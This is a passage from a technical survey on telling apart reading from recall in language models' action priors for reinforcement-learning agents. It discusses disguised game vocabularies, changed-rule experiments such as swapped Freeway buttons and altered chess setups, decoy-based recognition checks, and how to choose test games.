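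Another test increased the number of towers, their height and the number of targets together. Gemini 3 Pro solved larger problems in the graph version than in the ordinary one, but it also started making mistakes on smaller problems. Bohnet and colleagues note that some of the extra failures may come from the unusual presentation. So the model could plan without the familiar words, but the disguise made it less reliable.

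### When the disguise causes the mistakes

A disguise can lower a model's accuracy by introducing misleading words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block puzzles with fifteen sets of replacement names. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, but its accuracy on disguised versions of the same puzzles ranged from 5% to 47%.

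The model did worst when the new names formed a coherent story, such as one about gardening or legal proceedings, and when they suggested reversible pairs such as "open" and "close". Unrelated words lowered its accuracy less. Adding random noise to the model's internal representations of the replacement words, at an early stage of processing, raised its accuracy, which suggests that the words' ordinary meanings were interfering.

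One of the fifteen sets used random strings, and with that set the model explicitly recognised Blocksworld. It matched each string to a familiar action and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. A model can learn a published disguise during training, so it is safer to make up new names for each experiment.

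Mistakes also become more common as the disguise covers more of the vocabulary. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and relation names replaced. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them, respectively. The extra failures came from actions that were badly formed or against the rules, which looks more like trouble handling the new names than the loss of a remembered strategy.

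Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, compared three kinds of replacement label. In their game, an agent in a vault has to open every locked door with a limited number of actions. It can search for keys or combine objects into a machine that produces them. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 40 vaults with each kind of label.

| Labels | Example | Vaults solved | Typical problem |
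|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | Invented objects and rules |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | Lost track of objects |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | None reported |

With nonsense words, the model sometimes made up an entire fantasy game, including a "rune-sphere" that reset the vault and a "wardbane" to destroy it. It failed to keep track of what it was holding when the words were random strings, and tried to use objects that didn't exist. A researcher who tried only random strings might have concluded that the model couldn't play without familiar words.

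The difference between 24 and 26 is far too small to show that letters lead to more wins than nonsense words. The better reason to prefer letters is that the model invented no rules and made no tracking errors in the letter transcripts.

Random strings don't always reduce accuracy the most. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the exact resulting state. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state completely right 73.4% of the time with the original names, 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders such as "term1", and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that dictionary words bring in misleading meanings and that placeholders look too similar to each other.

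Since the best labels vary from task to task, a researcher should try several kinds and check that the model can use each. The researcher can do this by adapting this last task, asking the model what a few given actions would do in the ordinary game and in the disguised one. If the model predicts the results equally well in both but suggests worse actions in the disguised game, confusing labels are unlikely to be the cause.

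### A disguised Lunar Lander

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, presented at a workshop in August 2026, is the study closest to reinforcement learning. It asked language models to explain why trained agents had failed at Lunar Lander, a standard practice problem in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft between two markers. It did not test how the models choose actions.

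They collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one. For the disguised version, they removed every reference to Lunar Lander and reversed the way the prompt presented the state. The models produced 132 explanations, one per model for each failure. GPT-5 then scored all the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, which it judged against an explanation written by a person.

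Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 when the game was disguised, but rose for DeepSeek-R1. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with the first two models relying on remembered facts about Lunar Lander and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the recorded flight. But a reversed state can also be harder to read, which could lower correctness even if a model wasn't relying on memory. GPT-5 also scored its own explanations, though one of the researchers reviewed the scores and found them mostly reliable.

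The researchers doubt that the disguise fully suppressed the models' prior knowledge, because it changed the results only modestly. The ordinary prompt includes actions such as "Fire main engine" and readings for whether each leg is touching the ground. If the disguised version kept those words, many readers would still guess the game. The researchers don't report asking the models whether they recognised the game.

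### A recognition check with decoys

Checking whether the model recognises the game takes little work. The researcher opens a new session, gives the model the same description that it will receive when it suggests actions, and asks which existing game, if any, the description matches. The session has to be separate because the question encourages the model to think of a known game, which could then affect its suggestions. Each description also needs its own session so that earlier answers don't carry over.

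The test also needs decoys, which are descriptions that resemble the disguised game but don't match it. Otherwise, a model that answers "tic-tac-toe" whenever two players take turns claiming numbers would appear to recognise the game every time.

A good decoy for Magic Square changes the winning total from 15 to 16. There are still eight winning sets of three numbers, so the two games look almost identical. But the decoy is a different game from tic-tac-toe, because the centre square in tic-tac-toe belongs to four lines and no number in the decoy belongs to more than three winning sets. A model that identifies the decoy as tic-tac-toe is therefore wrong.

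Let H be the share of disguised games for which the model gives the right name, and F the share of decoys for which it gives that same name. If the model recognises the game with probability R and otherwise gives the name as often as it does for decoys, then

H = R + (1 − R)F, which gives R = (H − F) / (1 − F).

Suppose the model answers "tic-tac-toe" for 80% of the disguised descriptions and 60% of the decoys. The estimated recognition rate is then (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 50%. This estimate is noisy when there are few answers, since each raw percentage could be off by about 15 points with 40 answers per condition, and by about 7 with 200. Here too, several wordings are better than one, because a single phrase might reveal which game it is.

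A direct question can also overstate recognition, because a model may identify a game when asked but not recall it while suggesting actions. Counting how often the model names the game unprompted in its reasoning is likely to understate recognition. Reporting both rates gives a rough range.

If the model names the disguised game no more often than the decoys, never mentions it in its reasoning, and still suggests good actions, those suggestions are unlikely to come from recalling that game. If it does recognise the game, the researcher can disguise it further or change the game itself so that the remembered strategy no longer works.

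## Changing the rules so that the description and memory disagree

Changing a rule is a sharper test than removing or disguising part of the prompt, because reading and recall then predict different actions. If the up and down buttons in *Freeway* are swapped, for example, a model that reads the prompt should favour action 2, while one that recalls the usual numbers should favour action 1. Removing or disguising part of the prompt either makes the action prior worse or leaves it about the same, and both results have several explanations. With a changed rule, even a wrong answer is informative, since a confused model has no particular reason to pick exactly the action that used to be right. The test also still works if the model recognises the game, which would defeat a disguise, and it works best when the model knows the original well.

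The edit should be as small as possible. *MemHarness* (2026) includes a method for testing agents' stored memories on household tasks, and the method would also suit games. A language model changes one fact so that the memory no longer applies, keeps the names, style and length the same, and adds a line stating what it changed.

Changing the prompt is enough to measure the model's action distribution, but measuring an agent's return requires changing the game to match. Otherwise, a model that reads the prompt lowers the agent's score by suggesting actions suited to the wrong rules. This could have happened with LLM-Explorer, whose prompt wrongly listed penalties for *Alien*.

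### Buttons, rewards and dynamics

Swapping the buttons, so that action 1 moves down and action 2 moves up, tests whether the model reads the action list. A model can still recall "go up" from the original game and find the new number in the list, so the swap doesn't test where the strategy came from.

Reversing the reward tests whether the model reads the goal. If each crossing loses a point, "up" should become less probable, but staying put and moving down are equally good, so no single action is correct. A better test starts the character at the top and awards a point for reaching the bottom. A model that reads the goal should then suggest "down", and one that recalls "go up" will fail even if it looks up the right number for "up".

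Using both changes, separately and together, distinguishes four kinds of model. The table shows which action number each would favour.

| Prompt | Reads the goal and the list | Recalls "go up", reads the list | Reads the goal, recalls the numbers | Recalls both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buttons swapped | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal at the bottom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both changes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

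The prompt with both changes can't by itself distinguish a model that reads everything from one that reads nothing, because the changes cancel out and both models give the same answer. All four prompts together identify the model, since no two columns are the same.

Changing the dynamics tests whether the model can infer a strategy from the rules. Suppose the description adds that a move up or down works only if the character stood still on the previous step. The agent now has to alternate between standing still and moving up, a strategy that isn't in the description. The best prior that ignores the game state gives "stay" and "up" a probability of 0.5 each, and without cars the agent scores its first point after 80 steps on average. With a typical prior for the ordinary game, such as 0.1 for "stay", 0.7 for "up" and 0.2 for "down", it takes about 390 steps because the agent rarely stands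 still. Recalling "keep moving up" from the ordinary game would not lead a model to recommend standing still.

### How far the distribution moves

When two buttons are swapped, the researcher can calculate how close the model's answer is to each prediction. Suppose the model's usual prior for actions 0, 1 and 2 is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). After the swap, the prior should be (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) if the model reads the description, and unchanged if it recalls the usual numbers. Suppose the model produces (0.1, 0.35, 0.55).

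For any action whose probability should change,

share of the way to reading = (observed − recall) / (reading − recall).

For action 2, this gives (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.7, so the observed distribution lies 70% of the way from recall to reading. Action 1 gives the same result, (0.35 − 0.7) / (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.7.

The figures for the two actions will sometimes differ. If the model had produced (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the figure would be 100% for action 1 and 20% for action 2. The model would have stopped recommending the old button but moved the probability to standing still instead of to the new button. Averaging the two figures would hide this, so the researcher should report both.

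The calculation also works only when the usual prior clearly favours one button. If the ordinary prompt gives 0.47 to action 1 and 0.43 to action 2, the two predictions are only 0.04 apart, so a random fluctuation of that size could move the result from 0% to 100%. As with any edit, the shift should be larger than the one caused by a harmless change of about two words.

### When the average hides two kinds of answer

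A result of 70% might mean that the model compromises every time. It might also mean that the model reads the new list in 70% of its answers and recalls the old numbers in the other 30%. The average is exactly the same:

0.7 × (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) = (0.1, 0.35, 0.55).

In the swapped game without cars, an agent that explores with the compromise table scores its first point after about 91 steps on average. In the mixed case, seven in ten agents get a table that lowers this average to 39 steps. The other three in ten get a table that raises it to about 2 × 10¹¹ steps, so in practice they score nothing until the language model supplies a new table.

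The researcher therefore has to look at the individual tables. The probabilities for action 2 cluster around 0.55 in the compromise case but form two groups, at 0.2 and 0.7, in the mixed case, where no single table looks like the average.

Averaging over game positions also hides differences between models. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), Jain and Kumar tested six language models on 480 positions from Ludo, a dice game in which players race four pieces around a board. Each model chose the same move as a program that searches ahead in 40% to 46% of positions. But when a player had to choose between capturing a piece and bringing one home, DeepSeek-Chat agreed with the program 0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 88%. When the choice was between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one, DeepSeek-Chat agreed 88% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 5%.

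### Chess with the knights and bishops swapped

In the best-known changed-rule experiment, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) took eleven kinds of task that language models did well and changed one of the usual conditions in each. In the chess task, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal.

GPT-4, then the strongest model available, judged 87.8% of the openings correctly with the normal setup and 53.6% with the swapped one. Guessing would get about 50%.

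A model that had overlooked the swap would also have done badly, so Wu and colleagues added a counterfactual comprehension check, an easier question whose answer differs between the old and new rules. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so it had taken in the new setup but still couldn't reliably use it to judge the moves.

The score doesn't show that GPT-4 fell back on ordinary chess, however. Half of the 400 openings were legal only with the normal setup and half only with the swapped one, so the swap reversed every correct answer. If GPT-4 had judged the openings exactly as it did in ordinary chess, where it scored 87.8%, it would have scored about 12% on the swapped version.

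A score near 50% could come from guessing, from using the old setup on some openings and the new one on others, or from calling every opening illegal. Scoring the two halves separately would at least reveal a model that always answers "illegal", because it would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other.

Another test used SET, a game played with cards that vary in colour, shape, shading and number. Three cards form a set if, for each of these features, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number so that exactly two of the cards had to match. They gave GPT-4 twelve cards, pointed out two members of a set, and asked for the third. Its score fell from 100% to 61%, although it passed 96% of the comprehension checks.

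The new SET rule also makes the task harder, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with memory. Under the normal rules, any two cards determine the third. Under the changed rule, two cards in the deck would complete the set, and the player has to check which one is on the table.

GPT-4 got 21% right under the new SET rule when Wu and colleagues didn't ask it to reason step by step, and 61% when they did. Current models usually reason at length before answering, so their results could be very different.

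### Recent results with changed rules

No published study appears to have run the swapped-button test on an action prior from a current model. The closest recent results come from other tasks and are mixed.

Small models still have trouble with rules that contradict what they know. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the problems used invented rules that contradicted familiar facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The researchers examined the models' written reasoning and concluded that the models were reciting what they had memorised.

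*Baba is LLM* (2025) tested language models on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules are written on blocks inside each level. The player changes the rules by pushing the blocks around. GPT-4o and other large models did better than small ones, which struggled to apply rule changes. Further training on the game improved two small models' analysis of the levels but didn't significantly improve their solutions.

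Stronger models can apply formal rules accurately. In Świechowski and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the exact result of a single move more than 95% of the time, averaged over 35 games. The tests also included a changed-rule experiment by accident, because the written rules of a trading game called *farmers* leave out two lines that any player would expect. Under the rules as written, a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any stock of other commodities.

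Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the results of moves as if the missing lines were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it correctly identified the omissions. So it could detect the missing rules, but it still predicted results according to the game that the rules were presumably meant to describe.

### Failure from difficulty or disbelief

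The *farmers* result supports the objection that a model may fail a changed-rule test even if it read the description carefully. It may take the odd rule for a mistake and correct it, or the new rule may be harder to use.

Swapping the buttons barely changes the difficulty of the task, since "action 2 moves up" is no harder to use than "action 1 moves up". Moving the goal to the bottom changes the difficulty almost as little. Altering the dynamics makes the task harder, because alternating between two actions is a more complicated plan than repeating one.

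For altered dynamics, the researcher can make the same change in a version of the game that the model doesn't recognise, so that the new rule doesn't contradict a familiar one. Suppose the model's score falls by 30 points when the rule changes in *Freeway*, but by only 5 points in the unrecognised version. Then about 5 points of the fall are probably due to the new rule being harder, and the other 25 to the conflict with the known game.

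Worked examples can also show whether the model is capable of following the new rule. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. It got 38.6% right without examples and 88.4% after sixteen, so it could follow the rule more often than its first score suggested. In a test of an action prior, the examples should come from a different game so that they don't give away the answer.

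To test whether the model disbelieves the changed rule, the researcher can add a sentence saying that the rule is intentional and differs from the usual game. If the prior then moves to the right action, the model was probably treating the rule as a mistake. But the sentence also draws attention to the change, so it could help a model that had overlooked it. Comprehension questions help to separate these cases. For *Freeway*, the researcher could ask which number moves the character up, where it scores, and what happens if it moves twice in a row.

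Like the recognition question, these belong in a separate session. The combined results suggest the following explanations:

| Comprehension check | Action prior | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows the old rule | The model missed or rejected the change |
| Right | Follows the old rule, but improves when told the change is intentional | The model doubted the rule or paid it too little attention |
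| Right | Follows the old rule even when told | The model knows the new rule but doesn't use it |
| Right | Follows the new rule | The model used the part of the description that changed |

A model can also pass because the changed rule is itself familiar. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to place objects in a room using altered compass directions. It got 98% right with the usual directions and 71% with north and south swapped, but only 23% with east and west swapped. They suggest that the north–south swap was easier because some graphics programs draw the vertical axis the other way up. Their chess setup also exists in a published variant, Chess960. A safer test uses an arbitrary change that appears in no known version of the game.

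All of these tests give the model the new rule. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) instead hides unusual rules from the model, which tests whether it can discover them from play.

### Games that reassign the roles every time

A changed game, like a disguised one, stops being a good test once it appears in training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating new rules for every episode, so no fixed strategy can work.

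*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game called Read to Fight Monsters. In one episode, the agent has to defeat the Order of the Forest. According to a document, goblins belong to this team and "fanatical" weapons beat fire monsters. If a fire goblin and a fanatical sword are on the board, the agent has to fetch the sword and then attack the goblin. The next episode reshuffles which monsters belong to which team and which weapons beat which monsters. The test episodes use none of the combinations from training.

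On the simplest version of the game, with new combinations, Zhong and colleagues' agent won 83% of games, while four simpler designs each won 49%. The simpler designs had learned to attack the right monster but often picked up a random weapon. Because there were two weapons to choose from, an agent could ignore the text about weapons and still win about half its games.

The full version has moving monsters, larger teams and more varied sentences. Agents trained on a 10 × 10 board won 61% of games with combinations seen in training and 43% with new ones. Human players could win consistently.

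*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) presents Messenger, a game that makes memorised answers harmful. The agent has to collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Two games can look identical but assign these roles to different characters, and the agent can tell them apart only by reading a manual. A character that carries the message in a test game never carried it in training, and the same restriction applies to the goal.

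Hanjie and colleagues' agent, EMMA, learned which description belonged to which character and won 85% of test games in each of the first two stages. The agent from *RTFM*, which they adapted for comparison, won 98% of the first stage's training games but only 2.5% of its test games, while random play won 7.8%. The *RTFM* agent had all the information it needed, but it did worse than random play because it had memorised which characters to approach in training.

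The third stage adds enemies that look the same as the message carrier and the goal, so the agent can tell them apart only by how they move. A manual might describe the fleeing mage as the goal and the chasing mage as an enemy. EMMA's win rate fell to 10%, compared with 84% for expert human players. EMMA could match a name to a character but had trouble matching a description of movement to the movement on screen.

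Hanjie and colleagues also deleted one of the three descriptions in the second stage. A reader could still work out the missing role by elimination, but EMMA won only 33% of these games. It used the remaining descriptions but did not infer the missing role.

The agents trained on *RTFM* and Messenger learned from the games themselves, so they recalled earlier episodes, not internet text about a famous game. Changing the rules would still work as a test of a language model's action prior. In *Freeway*, a program could randomly choose the button numbers and the scoring side for each prompt. A model that always favoured action 1 would then be right only half the time. *RTFM* and Messenger are less suitable for testing a prior that doesn't see the game state, since the direction to an object such as a sword depends on where the agent is standing. A researcher could instead ask the model which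 object to fetch.

### What a wrong prior costs

If a prior gives the needed action a probability of 2%, the agent tries it about once in 50 exploratory steps. There is a 36% chance that it won't try the action in the first 50 (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Once ε has fallen to 0.1, one step in ten is exploratory, so the agent tries the action about once in 500 steps unless its learned values favour it.

This delay may be tolerable if a single try earns a reward. If the agent has to take the action three times in a row, the chance of doing so on any three exploratory steps is 0.02³, or one in 125,000. If exploration chose uniformly among three available actions, the chance would be one in 27.

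A DQN agent can recover from a misleading prior once it finds a reward, because the prior affects only its exploratory moves. However, those moves may never lead it to a first reward.

One remedy is to mix the prior with uniform exploration:

new prior = (1 − m) × old prior + m / |A|.

With three actions and m = 0.3, the probability of an action rises from 2% to 11.4%, about one exploratory step in nine. This works well when a single action is enough, but less well when the agent needs a long sequence. In the swapped *Freeway* with the old prior (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), even m = 0.5 leaves "down" about twice as likely as "up". The average wait for the first point falls from 2 × 10¹¹ steps to about 4.6 million, which is still far too long.

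Using uniform exploration for some whole episodes would be better. The agent would keep its usual average wait of 630 steps in those episodes, provided they were long enough, but it would get no help from a good prior.

### Correcting the language model itself

Another way to correct a prior is to show the language model what happened and ask again, as LLM-Explorer does, but this can backfire with small models. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested two of them on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After the prompt showed an illegal action failing, both models became more likely to suggest it again. The average shift corresponds to a factor of about 8 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and about 46 for the one with 1.5 billion. Much of the effect came from copying, because a model is more likely to repeat an action that appears in its prompt.

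The larger model became less likely to repeat legal moves that had made the puzzle unsolvable, but that result comes from only 15 positions. Larger models may well respond better to feedback. A researcher can check this by comparing the probability a model gives an action before and after the failed attempt is added to the prompt.

Reinforcement learning can also correct the language model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had learned beforehand. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In the changed version, the key never works and the agent needs a hammer.

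A single failure could just be bad luck. If the rule changes in a fraction v of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures is

v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

For v = 0.05, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so the best policy is to switch after two failures with the key.

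Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching these probabilities. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time, so they made the right choice more often in both cases.

Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch to the hammer only if they already tried it often enough. When the training games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When the games showed it in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned it. In those runs, reinforcement learning reduced the hammer's initially small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still worked in most games and the algorithm kept rewarding it.

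The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle. If they all fail or all succeed, it learns nothing, so it needs groups in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. If each attempt has probability w of doing this, a group of N attempts contains a winner with probability

1 − (1 − w)ᴺ.

Adding these probabilities over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had about a 50% chance of learning the switch when this number was about 35, compared with about 10% when it was 10 and about 90% when it was 80. The threshold varied with the learning rate and model size, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so 35 doesn't apply to every setup.

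For example, if w is 2% and each group has four attempts, about 7.8% of groups succeed, so reaching 35 successful groups takes about 450 groups, or 1,800 attempts. If w is 0.02%, reaching 35 takes about 175,000 attempts.

With more training, an agent can therefore learn to use a rare action. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran the 1-in-232 case 20 more times with four or eight times the original training budget. The agent learned to use the hammer in 15 of these runs, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

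## Choosing games with and without established strategies

Another way to test for recall is to choose a game with no established strategy. If a language model was not trained on any good strategy for a game, and its action prior still helps an agent learn the game, the help can't have come from recalling one.

Hao and colleagues make this argument about *Ms. Pac-Man*. LLM-Explorer raised the score in that game, although they say it requires "more localized and fine-grained actions without an obvious pre-existing strategy".

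The argument holds only if the training data contains no useful strategy for the game and the improvement depends on information in the prior specific to that game. The second condition is needed because almost any uneven distribution might help a little. Both conditions are doubtful for *Ms. Pac-Man*.

### *Ms. Pac-Man* as a game without a strategy

Hao and colleagues judged that *Ms. Pac-Man* had no obvious strategy, but they didn't measure how much people had written about the game or check whether a useful strategy fits in a sentence. It is one of the best-known arcade games, and people have been publishing advice about it since the early 1980s. Some of that advice is short, such as eating a power pellet when the ghosts are close and then chasing them.

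The game does require local decisions, because whether to go left depends on the walls, pellets and ghosts nearby. But a prior that doesn't depend on the game state can't contain such decisions, whether the model reads the task or recalls the game.

Suppose that up, down, left and right are each the best move in a quarter of positions. The chance that an exploratory move is the best one is

¼ p(up) + ¼ p(down) + ¼ p(left) + ¼ p(right).

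The chance is 25% for any prior that splits all its probability among the four directions, whether or not the split is even. It is 20% for a uniform prior that also includes standing still. The model can therefore improve on this measure only by ruling out standing still, which it could do without knowing that the game has a maze.

A state-free prior, whatever its source, can help less in games that depend more on local decisions. LLM-Explorer's results fit this pattern. Four of the fifteen Atari games take place in mazes, and their human-normalised scores rose by 0.33 percentage points in *Alien*, 0.25 in *Amidar*, 0.12 in *Bank Heist* and 1.19 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with 52 in *Freeway*. Hao and colleagues say that their method "performs well" on tasks like *Ms. Pac-Man*, but the agent's final score there was only 2.75%.

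*Hero*, a game about exploring caves, would have been a better example. Its score rose from 1.38% to 5.58%, and it has no obvious winning direction. But *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest* have no winning direction either, and their scores fell slightly. With fifteen games and three runs per game, at least one complicated game was likely to improve by chance. A researcher who wants to use this argument should therefore sort the games into groups before seeing any scores.

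### How far a single action goes

Older Atari results from two simple players tested by Bellemare and colleagues show how much a player can score with no description, no memory and no view of the screen. The table compares their scores with those of Hao and colleagues' agents, in game points. The random and human scores for *Ms. Pac-Man* come from *Reflective Policy Optimization* (2024).

| Player | *Freeway* | *Ms. Pac-Man* | *Alien* |
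|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 307 | 228 |
| One action, always | 21.0 | 210 | 140 |
| One action 95% of the time, otherwise random | 22.5 | 505.5 | 313.9 |
| DQN alone | 5.3 | 411 | 245 |
| DQN with LLM-Explorer | 20.6 | 490 | 268 |
| Human reference | 29.6 | 6,952 | about 7,000 |

The 95% player beat DQN with LLM-Explorer in all three games, and also in *Seaquest*, by 451 points to 196. Bellemare and colleagues used older test conditions and reported the action that worked best in each game, so the narrow leads may mean nothing. But a player that never learns can evidently reach scores like these, so they can't show that a language model understood the game.

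In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the 5% of random moves more than doubles the score. A player that only presses left probably runs into a wall and stays there, while an occasional random move takes it into another corridor, where pressing left collects more pellets.

*Freeway* is different because repeating one action gets 71% of the human score. Researchers knew this long before LLM-Explorer. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) explains that a random player will almost certainly never score within 100,000 frames, because cars keep knocking it back, and that the solution is to choose "up" far more often for stretches of time. Its agent did this without being told which direction to go. The researchers lowered the agent's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.01, so it almost always chose the action it currently preferred, and it soon found its first rewards.

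Training can also produce an agent that ignores the screen. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) reduced trained Atari agents to small diagrams of their decisions, which showed that the *Freeway* agent pressed "up" at every step.

A low score in a famous game is poor evidence that a model remembers nothing about it, because the model may know the goal and still play badly, even when it sees the screen. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games, giving it recent images and a list of actions but no description. GPT-4o scored 21 in *Freeway*, the same as repeating the single best action. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, both famous games with many published walkthroughs, it scored 0 and −158, compared with human scores of 4,753 and 6,464. It often identified the goal but couldn't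 time its moves.

Players can gain far more from using the current position in *Ms. Pac-Man* than in *Freeway*. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests, UCT, a search program that simulates possible futures from the current state, scored 22,336 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, more than three times the human reference score. It scored 0.4 in *Freeway*, probably because its simulations rarely ran long enough for the chicken to reach the far side of the road.

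### Four scales for classifying games

An established strategy is one that is widely written about and can be stated briefly. A strategy can have one of these properties without the other, so a researcher should measure each separately. It's also worth measuring how well a policy that ignores the state can do, and checking whether the game is newer than the model's training data.

The researcher can estimate how much people have written about a game by counting the guides and forum discussions that mention it in a large public collection of web text. The model may not have learned from all of that text, so the researcher should also ask it about the game in a separate session, giving only the game's name. Mixing in questions about invented games would show how often the model makes up a plausible answer.

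A researcher can test whether a game's strategy fits in a sentence by asking a few experienced players for their best advice in at most twenty words. Newcomers then play the game, half with the advice and half without. If those with the advice score much higher, the game has a brief strategy. This test is more reliable than asking whether a strategy seems obvious.

The value of a state-free policy is

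state-free share = (best state-free score − random score) / (human score − random score).

With the 95% player as the state-free policy, the share is 76% in *Freeway*, 3% in *Ms. Pac-Man* and about 1% in *Alien*. These figures are lower limits because a mixture of actions might score higher.

The researcher should use one set of episodes to choose the action and another to measure its score. If eighteen actions are equally good and equally noisy to measure, the highest measurement will be about 1.8 standard errors too high on average.

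The episodes should also use sticky actions, since a memorised sequence of moves doesn't depend on the screen either. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) simplified trained agents for seven deterministic Atari games until they ignored the screen completely, and they still played as well as before. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which relies on the game repeating itself exactly. It scored 6,909 in *Asterix*, compared with 3,501 for DQN, but failed once they added small random disturbances. With sticky actions, a high state-free share means that a general preference for some actions works, not just one memorised sequence.

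The Brute also scored only 1.1 in *Freeway*, where holding "up" gets 21. An automatic search can miss even a simple policy, so the researcher should try holding each action for a whole game.

The last check is whether the game was released after the model's training data ends. The result applies only to that model version, since a later model's training data may include the game.

The table places some example games on these scales. Two of them are invented. In the loading game, a worker pushes crates against a conveyor belt and earns a point for each one that reaches the left wall. In the courier game, a cyclist delivers parcels around a town while avoiding dogs.

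| Game | Amount written | Brief advice | State-free share | Newer than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | Large | Keep moving up | 76% | No |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Very large | Eat a power pellet near ghosts, then chase them | 3% | No |
| Nim | Very large | Leave a Nim-sum of zero | Low | No |
| Loading game | None | Keep pushing left | High | Yes |
| Courier game | None | Deliver the nearest parcel first | Low | Yes |

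Nim has an established strategy, but a prior that ignores the game state can't express it, because the correct pile to take from changes from move to move. A model could therefore recall the strategy perfectly and still produce a useless table of probabilities.

### Varying fame and simplicity separately

*Freeway* and *Ms. Pac-Man* are both famous and differ mainly in how much a player can achieve by repeating one action, so comparing them tests the effect of simplicity. Recall depends on how much people have written about a game, so testing for it requires comparing famous games with new ones that are equally simple.

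Here are two invented sets of results, showing how many percentage points a prior adds to the human-normalised score:

| Kind of game | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, one action goes far | 50 | 50 |
| New, one action goes far | 48 | 10 |
| Famous, best action depends on position | 1 | 1 |
| New, best action depends on position | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who tested only famous games would see the same gains, 50 and 1, in Result A and Result B. In Result A, the prior works almost as well in a new simple game as in a famous one, so recalling a particular game can't be very important. In Result B, the prior loses four fifths of its benefit in the new simple game, as we would expect if the model were recalling the famous one.

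The games in the two bottom rows don't help to separate reading from recall, because a state-free prior can barely improve performance on them. Hao and colleagues' argument relies on a game of this kind.

The comparison in the top two rows is fair only if the games are otherwise alike. The new game should have the same number of actions as the famous one, and a similar state-free share and wait for the first reward under uniform exploration. If the loading game gave a point for every push, a DQN agent would learn it quickly without help, and the prior would add little even if the model had read the description perfectly. This may have happened in *Crazy Climber*, where the obvious advice is also "up". The climber earns points for every row of windows, and plain DQN already scored 25.1%, which LLM-Explorer raised only to 27.6%.

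One famous game and one new game aren't enough, because any two games differ in ways the experimenter didn't think to match. Ten of each would be much better. A program can generate the new ones by varying the direction, the obstacle and the number of steps to the goal.

### Checking a famous game for memorised content

When a researcher has to use an existing game, it helps to check what the model remembers about it. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tested 13 models on six well-known games, includes two such checks.

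For *Super Mario Bros.*, the researchers shuffled images from the opening level and asked the models to put them in order. Only a few models did moderately well, and success at this didn't significantly predict how well a model played. For *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game told mainly through dialogue, they compared the models' output with transcripts published by fans. Models whose output was more similar to the transcripts tended to score higher. This correlation disappeared when the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly. They made all three changes together, so it's unclear which one mattered.

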